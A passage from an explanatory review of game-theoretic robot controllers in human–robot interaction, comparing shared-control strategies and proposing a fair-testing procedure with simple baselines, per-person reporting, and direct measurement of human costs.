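With the complementary robot, the load stops in the same place no matter how much the person cares. A person who discovers this has little reason to try harder. In the last row, the robot pushes the load away from the mark. With the copying robot, the result depends heavily on the person, which matches Flipse's warning that this strategy could increase the differences between people.

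In Flipse's experiment with 18 people, the copying robot and the complementary robot both improved performance compared with manual control, and the complementary robot improved it more. People also had a smaller share of the control with the complementary robot, according to both the robot's estimate and their own. Flipse recommends the copying strategy for designers who want people to stay involved as well as perform better.

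The comparison between the two robots is the most useful part because both used the same game and only the robot's cost function changed. It supports the claim that the choice of cost function affects both performance and people's part in the task. But a person's share of control doesn't measure their effort. In the load game, a person working with a robot that copies their push contributes exactly half of the combined push, even if they barely push at all. The thesis's comparison with manual control also can't show whether either robot needed the game model to perform as it did.

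Better steering does not necessarily make driving safer. Flipse cites a real driving experiment in which people with force guidance on the wheel drove 7 km/h faster on average than those without it, which could cancel some of the safety benefit. This effect would not have appeared in a trial that fixed the speed.

Studies of whether drivers fit a game model are also less clear than they may appear. Franceschi and colleagues cite one in which six people drove with an automated steering system programmed to play a non-cooperative game. *Role Arbitration* reports that their behaviour fit the non-cooperative model better than standard optimal control, but *Modeling and analysis* reports that this was true of three of the six.

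### Tasks without contact

When the person and the robot don't touch, the robot can often benefit by making the person give way. A trial of the merging car that Dragan described in 2017 would count another driver's braking as a success if it measured only the car's progress. The same problem arises when Nikolaidis and colleagues' robot persuades a person to carry a table in the direction the robot prefers.

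More recent trials have often lacked a simple baseline. Christie and Losey compared their drone only with another game-solving planner, and Soni and Fox used only one vehicle policy, so neither study can show whether a simpler robot would have done as well. Bansal and colleagues' pilot study included two robots with fixed strategies, and its game-based robot did worse compared with them than the researchers had expected. The study was small, but it shows why designers should include simple robots in their comparisons.

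### A procedure for a fair test

A designer should build at least three alternatives to the game-based robot: one that treats the person as a moving obstacle, one that assumes they have a fixed policy, and one that assumes they share the robot's cost. Comparing the obstacle robot with the fixed-policy robot shows whether modeling people's immediate reactions helps, and comparing the fixed-policy robot with the game-based one shows whether modeling how they change their policy helps. Comparing the shared-cost robot with the game-based one shows whether the two cost functions conflict enough to matter.

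All the robots should have the same sensors, speed limits and safety stops, and the designer should spend as much time tuning the simple controllers as the game-based one. If the game-based controller estimates something about each person, the comparison should also include a version that uses the average estimate for everyone. For the wrist exoskeleton, the researchers could also give some people a robot that uses another participant's weights. If people did as well with those weights as with their own, the robot would not need to estimate each person's weights.

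Each person should work with every robot, in random order and for long enough to get used to each one. The designer should report the first few trials, when people are still learning, separately from the last few. Five participants are seldom enough, because even if all five do better with one robot, a sign test gives $p=0.06$.

The designer should run the final test with people whose data was not used to tune the robot, because a model that fits some people's habits may not work for others. Averages can also depend on who takes part. In the earlier handover example, the robot that expects a short-sighted person has the lower average cost only if more than half of the participants are short-sighted. The designer should therefore report each person's results as well as the average.

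The trial has to measure both players' costs. Calculating the person's cost with the weights that the robot has estimated can hide the harm that the test should detect. When someone in the exoskeleton stops pushing, the estimated weight on error falls almost to zero, and so does the calculated cost of any error. But they may have stopped because they are tired, and still care about the result. It is safer to measure errors, time, force and muscle activity directly, and to ask people about the robot afterwards. Force alone can also mislead, because people can tense opposing muscles without producing any net torque. The wrist researchers checked for this tensing and found no increase.

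A designer should suspect that the robot gains at the person's expense if the robot's cost falls while the person's rises, if people do better as soon as the robot changes its rule, or if the robot's advantage disappears once people learn its objective. The advantage would disappear in this way if it depended on misplaced trust. A drop in the person's effort may or may not be a good sign, depending on the task.

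The designer should decide before the trial how much extra cost to the person is acceptable, relative to the person's cost with the best simple robot. In the load game, the person's cost is 0.67 with a robot that does nothing and 0.54 with the robot that leads, but 0.46 or less with any of the other active robots in that table.
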